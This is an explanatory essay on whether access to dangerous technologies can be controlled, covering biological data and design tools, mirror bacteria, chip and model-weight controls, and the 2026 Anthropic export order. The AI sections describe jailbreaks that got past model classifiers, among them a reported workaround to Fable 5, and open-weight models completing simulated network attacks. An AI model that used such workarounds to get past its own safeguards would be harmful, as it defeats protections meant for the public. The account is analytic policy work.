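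In February 2026 more than 100 researchers backed a proposal in the journal *Science* to restrict a small part of new biological data. It would sort data into levels, similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories. The highest levels would cover results that link changes in a dangerous virus's genes to how well it spreads, causes disease or escapes immunity. Vetted researchers could still work with these data on secure computers. Scientists already apply for access to much human genetic data, though the purpose there is to protect privacy.

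The proposal has no legal force, and no agency runs such a system. It also cannot restrict data that is already public. Its advantage over most attempts to control information is that these results are expensive to produce. They come from careful experiments in fairly few specialised laboratories, so access is easier to control before publication than afterwards. The burden would fall on researchers who are tracking an outbreak or designing a vaccine, especially those without good connections to the institutions that grant access. Whether that burden is justified depends on how narrow the top levels stay.

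### Biological AI tools

The case for restricting data is mainly about AI models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. According to IFP, researchers used one of these models, Evo 2, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Some were so different from any known virus that they would count as new species. These viruses cannot infect people, and scientists hope to use similar ones to treat drug-resistant infections.

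Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters and alter them, so someone who has the missing data can train it further. Controls on data and controls on tools therefore depend on each other, and a restriction that only the original developer applies does not last once the model is public.

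Access to these tools depends mostly on their developers' choices. Many developers are academic groups that publish everything on principle. Controls on chips would not restrict their models either, because these take far less computing power to train than the largest language models. For now, the main reassurance is that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. As the tools improve, screening software will have to recognise what a sequence could do, not only whether it resembles a known pathogen. IFP reports that developers are working on such software with help from the same kind of AI.

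### How much skill does it still take?

If DNA, data and design tools are all fairly easy to get, much of the remaining protection must come from the difficulty of the laboratory work. Two studies argued that this difficulty is considerable. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that poor management, secrecy and a lack of hands-on experience held back even some well-funded weapons programmes. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel found that the 2002 poliovirus synthesis depended on tacit knowledge that the published method did not convey. Aum Shinrikyo's failure to produce harmful anthrax is consistent with these findings.

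But these cases are old, and kits, commercial services and AI advice may since have replaced some of the skill required. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks as an agent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this knowledge helps in the laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.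 The others had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

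So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core steps, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The models tested are also well over a year old and much weaker than today's. But the work was easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the tasks. IFP's writers, whose employer helped to fund the trial, predict that it will probably be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect.

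Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the group without AI would complete the core steps. Only about half that many did, so the work was harder than specialists thought. This counts against Esvelt's remark that many high school students could now assemble the 1918 fragments, at least if he meant that most who tried would succeed. But more than half of the group learned to grow cells from online sources alone, though the researchers had expected that task to depend heavily on learning from a mentor. Tacit knowledge is evidently a much greater barrier to some tasks than to others. Five novices also completed all the core steps in eight weeks using only the internet, and an attacker could spend more time on them.

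The barrier matters less for people with training. *Competitive Compliance* (AEI, 2026) cites Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people could assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. Righetti's central estimate of the number able to cause an epidemic is higher, at 89,000, but both estimates are rough and they measure slightly different abilities. People can also hire the skill from contract laboratories and automated "cloud" laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who never touch the equipment. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to secure these laboratories. They would be a natural place to control access because, like DNA suppliers, they can see what the customer wants done.

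### Mirror-image bacteria

Some dangers may be easier to prevent before anyone knows how to create them. In line with this idea, an American policy of July 2026 treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue at all, the director of the National Institutes of Health said, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Scientists have reached the same view themselves, most clearly about bacteria that do not exist.

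Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals, plants and soil. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves and stopped.

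Nobody can confirm the danger without making a mirror bacterium. The scientists concluded that some mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients without handedness to survive, although they might starve because much of their food would have the wrong handedness. Deciding where research should stop is a harder problem, because mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but the same research brings a complete mirror cell closer. The recommendation is also voluntary.

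Still, conditions for restraint are about as good as they get. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that making one was at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money and expertise, so for now the work has to go through a few funders and laboratories. Chemists can make the useful molecules without the living cell, so little is lost by not making it. Publishing the warning was less risky than it would have been for Szilard in the "easy nukes" story, because readers cannot yet act on it. This would change if better tools made the work easy, and by then the warning would be common knowledge. If anyone did make a mirror bacterium, it could well be a black ball on the access reading, since a single escape might be enough to cause disaster and access controls could not reverse it.

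### Which parts are behind a gate?

As of 2026, work with listed pathogens in licensed laboratories is the only part of biotechnology where access is under strong, legally binding control. Access to synthetic DNA is partially controlled, and the controls will tighten for some American buyers in 2027. Access to published genomes and open-weight design tools is not controlled, and no later law can restrict it. The number of people able to build a virus has never been controlled either, and is limited only by how long the skills take to learn.

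This combination is probably tolerable for most of what biologists do, including nearly all genetic engineering, which is a white ball. It is much less tolerable for pandemic viruses. There has been no engineered pandemic so far more because few people are both skilled and willing than because of any control on access. If one person in a million is willing to attack, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one attacker is about 3 per cent among 30,000 capable people and about 8.5 per cent among 89,000.

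The danger depends on what those people could make. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. For agents that deadly, pandemic biology is a dark grey ball, which better screening, controlled machines and faster vaccines could lighten. For an agent that killed billions, it would be a black ball under today's access controls.

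## Can access to the most capable AI models be controlled?

Developers and governments can control access to the most capable AI models fairly well while the models run only on their developers' computers, and hardly at all once someone publishes them. Training such a model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. The result is a file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

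Training an AI model does about as well on the six tests as uranium enrichment, because it needs a scarce input from a few suppliers and large buildings that outsiders can see. A finished model does about as badly as encryption software, because the second user faces almost none of the first user's difficulties.

### Controls on chips, weights and users

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, can also require one company to get a licence for a particular product by sending it an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bureau sent Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, such letters about exports to China in 2025.

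Chip controls limit how much training a country's companies can do, but not very precisely. A company can use more of the older chips, rent advanced ones abroad or buy smuggled ones. The controls also have little effect on a model that already exists, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

The model's weights also need protection. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that competitors, governments and major terrorist groups may try to steal them. A developer can encrypt the weights, let very few employees access them and limit how much data can leave the data centre. These measures have to stop every attempt, because one theft is enough for the developer to lose control of who can use the model.

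Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access as a service. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, so the developer can refuse a request, keep records and close an account. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block the answers. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still receives nothing dangerous.

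People try to get past these safeguards with "jailbreaks", unusually phrased requests that trick the model or the classifiers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also carries a 10 per cent risk of a permanent ban, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, however long the attacker keeps trying. Detecting failed attempts is therefore very valuable, as it is with refused DNA orders. But a ban is difficult to enforce if the attacker can open another account under a false name.

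The strictest arrangement is to offer a model only to organisations the developer has vetted. Fewer people can then misuse it, and the developer can relax safeguards for organisations that need the dangerous abilities, such as companies looking for flaws in their own software.

### Credentials for sensitive answers

A developer who sees only the wording of a request often can't tell whether it is safe to answer. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. An attacker can also split a dangerous question into several that each look innocent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to users with credentials that are hard to fake.

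Under this proposal, developers and outside experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and choose a credential for each. Most answers would stay open to everyone. A middle category might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and the highest might require the certificate that a biologist needs to handle dangerous pathogens. As the model wrote an answer, another system would identify the answer's category and check the user's credentials. A user without the required credential would get a refusal and an explanation of how to qualify. In borderline cases, the developer could allow the answer but keep more detailed records.

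The case for credentials is strongest for questions that models already refuse to answer for anyone, because legitimate users lose nothing and may gain an answer. It is weaker for questions that models now answer freely, because honest users would face a new check. Wybitul estimates that this burden would be small in biology, where even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85 per cent of requests. By comparison, one existing classifier system already refuses about 0.5 per cent of requests by mistake.

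Wybitul concedes that the scheme would link people's real identities to what they ask, and that researchers in some countries could not get the certificates. Another problem is that a credential is evidence of training and employment but only weak evidence of intentions. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks would have qualified for the highest category. Computer security has nothing like a biosafety certificate, and many people who find software flaws work for themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether a classifier can reliably sort answers into such categories. Even with mediocre classifiers, though, identity checks would help by making it harder for an attacker to come back under a new name.

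### Falling training costs

All these controls apply to particular models, but other people can train their own, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a developer's money buys an amount of computation, which depends on the price of hardware, and the computation yields a level of performance, which depends on how efficient the algorithms are. If *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ converts money into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance, then performance is *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both conversions improve with time, and this has two effects:

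- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those with the largest budgets can move further ahead.

Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these halve the cost about every six and a half months, which closely matches the fall from $1,000 to $5. They also cite a company that claimed to match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price after two years, which is a slightly slower fall.

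If the trend held for a model that first cost $100 million to train, the cost of matching it would fall like this:

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $175,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide, since they are extrapolated from a trend in image recognition and leave out the cost of skilled staff. But they show why a capability is hard to keep scarce. A government that at first had to monitor a few large companies would, five years later, have to monitor everyone who could afford a small flat.

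The performance effect is more reassuring. The developers that spend the most usually discover a dangerous capability first, and they have better models by the time others reach it. They can warn people and use the better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have also been increasing their budgets quickly and keeping their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

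However, the lead may not help where attacking is much easier than defending. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a model can design a toxic agent for which even a better model may not find a cure. The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because latecomers keep improving after the leaders have stopped. Publishing the weights of a leading model also lets other people avoid the cost of training.

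### Mythos and the June 2026 export order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a small group of organisations to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public because of its skill at hacking, and warned that others would have similar models before long.

The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The size of its lead in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so more searching may explain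 much of the rise. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

Mythos Preview's lead was also short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it.

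On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later, on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

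The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, like those to Nvidia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists its two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the bureau tell a company that specific exports need a licence. Officials feared that foreign intelligence services would get hold of the models, as indicated by the headline of iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

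The immediate cause of the export controls was a jailbreak of Fable 5 that researchers at Amazon had found. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. It adds that every model Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

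Outsiders can't easily tell which side is right, because both had a lot at stake and the evidence is mostly private. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to reduce misuse, since anyone could get the same help elsewhere. The officials reasonably argued that one working jailbreak might lead to a broader one, though at the end of June Anthropic said nobody had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour.

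On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The government lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

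The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model it offers as a service. Anthropic cut off all its customers within hours, whereas no government could cut off everyone using a published model. But the only control available was crude. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to fix software. Export law is also poorly suited to such services. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights stay on servers in the United States and only the use of the model crosses a border, while open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

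Politicians objected too. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), conceded that the security concerns might be real but warned that opaque and unpredictable decisions could do wider harm. In Europe, the official in charge of technology policy called the shutdown another wake-up call. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* counts about 46 countries that are funding their own AI projects. If those projects succeed, there will be more suppliers, and an American order will restrict access less than it did in June.

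### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long such controls can delay access. It matches a new open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar performance in hacking tests, then counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

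The best open-weight model in those tests was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well as closed models from February on 70 short tasks, but only about as well as a closed model from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps to take over a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

Safeguards did little to restrict these open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

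Another test that summer suggested that the largest recent advances might be harder to match. According to NIST, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, failed all 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into full control of a program, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Developers can train a model partly on another model's answers, which is called distillation, but the classifiers on American services block most answers about advanced hacking, leaving developers few to copy. If that is right, monitored services slow down competitors as well as attackers.

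Any such delay was fairly short. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new test networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Mythos 5 had come out in June, so the lag was again within the four-to-seven-month range.

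Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the scores:

| Test network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version of the same network | Succeeded once | Came close but failed |
| Hardest network | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Each model made only ten attempts, too few to show which is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate on the first network could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent, and Mythos 5's from 3 to 56 per cent. The networks also had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended one. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be worse at the kind of task that Kimi K3 failed in a different test.

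Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Anyone can now download a model with roughly the abilities that the American government tried to keep from foreigners in June. Closed models have since improved, and two newer OpenAI models have completed the hardest network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed ones during 2027.

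Chip controls did not prevent a Chinese company from coming within about half a year of the leaders. These results don't show whether the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without them. AISI measured the lag only in computer security, and it may be different in other areas.

American developers have tightened access to some abilities. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on the same day as AISI's December results that no customer would be able to use Claude for research into breaking encryption. The announcement followed reports that the National Security Agency had urged AI companies to restrict such research.

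### Should governments try to stop the spread?

Supporters of non-proliferation want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose tracking advanced chips much like fissile material, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. They argue that a few capable attackers could do enormous harm, that chips are still a bottleneck, and that nobody can recall a model after its release.

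The main difficulty in controlling access is that the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking (the access effect), whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. Controls become too loose within a year unless governments monitor ever smaller users of computing power. One government also can't control access alone, because a company in any country with enough chips can publish its model's weights for the whole world.

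Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that controls on access can delay misuse but not provide lasting safety. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments and companies should use it to prepare. The success of this approach depends on whether they can finish preparing before the buffer ends.

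A five-month lag gives a company enough time to fix its web browser and send the fix to nearly all its users. A hospital with old equipment might need a year, which would leave it exposed for seven months. Poor countries waited more than two years for enough COVID-19 vaccine, so five months' warning of a model that could help someone start a pandemic would help much less. Such a lag can therefore protect well-run computer networks, but it can't protect the world's population from a pandemic unless vaccines and other defences can be deployed much faster.

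The buffer also helps only those defenders who have the better model. Anthropic at first admitted only American organisations to Project Glasswing, so foreign defenders had less time to prepare. Under the June order, users then lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the time between the model's release and the publication of a comparable open-weight model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means being able to withstand misuse and recover from it, for example through better software, reliable backups and quicker responses to disease. It works against any attacker, including one who stole the weights or trained a model in secret. Kapoor et al. expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and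 organisations change.

That expectation partly supports their case, because if organisations are slow to use AI, criminal groups may be slow too, which leaves more time to prepare. But it also weakens the case, because organisations may also be slow to build resilience, while one person can download a model and use it without an organisation's approval. Resilience also has limits where an attack takes far fewer resources than the defence. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour the attacker and, before such capabilities appear, to prepare ways to restrict their spread.

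The evidence from open-weight models is mixed so far, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about them, changed his mind about part of it. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since reached the same level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

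Then, in what some people called "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical software flaws and several major hacks made the news. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He still expects people to muddle through. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the strain on security teams may partly mean that they are fixing things.

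Lambert's original point was fair, because some of the warnings in April did suggest an immediate disaster. But a quiet month is weak evidence, since attackers need time to learn to use a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. A rise in disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret, because defenders looking for flaws would cause one even if attacks stayed the same. The number of successful attacks and the damage they did would be better evidence.

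Controlling access to the most capable AI models seems to limit their misuse for hacking only temporarily. Developers can restrict access to the stronger abilities of each new closed model, but about half a year later an open-weight model makes similar abilities available to anyone. So far the damage has been tolerable, because defenders have had the better tools first and can repair software quickly. There is much less reason to expect tolerable damage from a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Once someone had published its weights, only the controls on DNA, laboratories and equipment would remain.

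## What dangers remain when only states have access?

If governments could keep a dangerous technology from every private person, that would deal with Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. It would do little about the other types, in which the harm comes from governments, ordinary people with ordinary motives, or experts who make a mistake.

### Safe first strike

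A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have an incentive to do so. The Cold War came close to this situation. According to Bostrom, the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, nearly six times as many as today. The United States and the Soviet Union owned almost all of them. As far as anyone knows, access controls kept every warhead from private groups, but the two governments could still have devastated civilization in an afternoon.

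Fear of retaliation helped to prevent this. By the mid-1960s both countries had a fairly secure "second strike", the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Submarines were especially useful because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. Bombers could also be kept in the air at all times, but this was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. Missiles in hardened silos were another option, but a country with enough of them to guarantee retaliation might also have enough to disarm its enemy, which would make the enemy more nervous in a crisis.

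In the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that a secure second strike is impossible because submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time. Whichever side attacked first would destroy the other and survive relatively unscathed.

When retaliation would be weak, even a small chance of an enemy attack can give a government reason to strike first. Suppose a country would lose a share *a* of its people if it struck first and a share *b* if its enemy did. If its government puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *qb*, so striking first reduces expected losses whenever *q* is greater than *a*/*b*. If the enemy's forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, *a* might be 70 per cent and *b* 80 per cent, and the government would have to be almost 90 per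 cent sure of an attack. If retaliation would kill only 5 per cent, a 7 per cent chance of an attack would be enough. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it more reason to expect an attack.

The remaining danger comes from states that already have access, so restricting access cannot remove it. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors with nuclear weapons would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would launch a first strike. In a "safe first strike" world, however, leaders with ordinary motives would also have an incentive to strike first, so the probability that a given actor would do so could be close to one. Although a single pair of enemies can be enough for a catastrophe, keeping other states out still reduces the risk somewhat, because nine nuclear states form 36 possible pairs, whereas 20 would form 190.

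Historians and political scientists disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Second-strike forces may also have been less secure than people believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying the Navy once knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

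### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States can also secretly keep a technology they have promised to give up. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but continued to develop biological weapons, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

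Licences and background checks could not have prevented the Soviet smallpox weapons programme, because the government issuing the licences would also have been making the weapons. The guards who kept private citizens away from the smallpox also kept foreigners from finding out about it. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was secretly making biological weapons too, a fear much like the one that leads a state to strike first.

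### Worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. He adds that fossil fuels could have been more plentiful, clean energy more expensive and geoengineering impossible. He admits that a planet that sensitive might never have produced complex life, so he also suggests a more realistic variant. Industry might have found far more uses for CFCs, which are synthetic and very potent greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate might have appeared only after a long delay.

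Screening people for bad intentions would be useless when nearly everyone who drives a car or heats a house contributes to the harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of them. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

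A government could control access to the harmful activity by rationing it, and this could work even if some people evaded the limits. Emissions take years to build up, so officials can punish polluters afterwards, and a few cheats make little difference. But each state gains by leaving its own emissions unrestricted while the others restrict theirs. States can sometimes overcome this problem, as they did under the Montreal Protocol when they phased out CFCs because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

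### Surprising strangelets

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who first use it devastate civilization by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists miscalculated the power of another test, Castle Bravo. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier calculations had contained a similar mistake, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

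Bostrom doesn't regard this as a pure Type-0 case, because the scientists might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1 per cent risk, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. That would make it a Type-2a problem. In a pure Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle accelerator starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet.

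Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but the main risk is that such a calculation is wrong. Suppose the calculated chance is one in a billion, but one calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the true chance in those cases is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

Very few people can use a large accelerator, and they are highly qualified, so tighter access would exclude hardly anyone who might cause an accident. Having so few users could at least give those users time to check their work. But Bostrom warns that one group's caution makes little difference if less cautious groups soon get the same technology.

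### The High-tech Panopticon

Control of access also fails for a weapon like the glass bomb, whose ingredients are already everywhere. The remaining option is to stop people who have the means before they can use them. Bostrom calls this "preventive policing" and illustrates an extreme form of it with the "High-tech Panopticon".

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The name is deliberately Orwellian. AI software analyses the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and people and machines monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

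Bostrom calculates that if a monitoring system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of today's cost. He thinks that at that price the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. In the earlier example, there are 8,000 attackers in a world where everyone has the means. To reduce the chance of any attack with the doomsday agent to 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than one attacker in 800,000. With the city bomb, a system that stopped 90 per cent of attackers would still let through 800, who would kill 800 million people.

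Bostrom also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks there would probably be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after the loss of a few great cities. Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If one person in a million were a plotter, the authorities could wrongly imprison at most one innocent person in 10,000. If they wrongly imprisoned one in 100, they would lock up 80 million innocent people worldwide to catch 8,000 plotters.

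### What Bostrom claims for it

Bostrom claims that extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together protect civilization against most vulnerabilities. Surveillance alone would not be enough, since a government that sees everything its citizens do can still launch a first strike. He thinks surveillance might even make war between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. Global governance is also necessary because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others if a single malicious act could kill billions.

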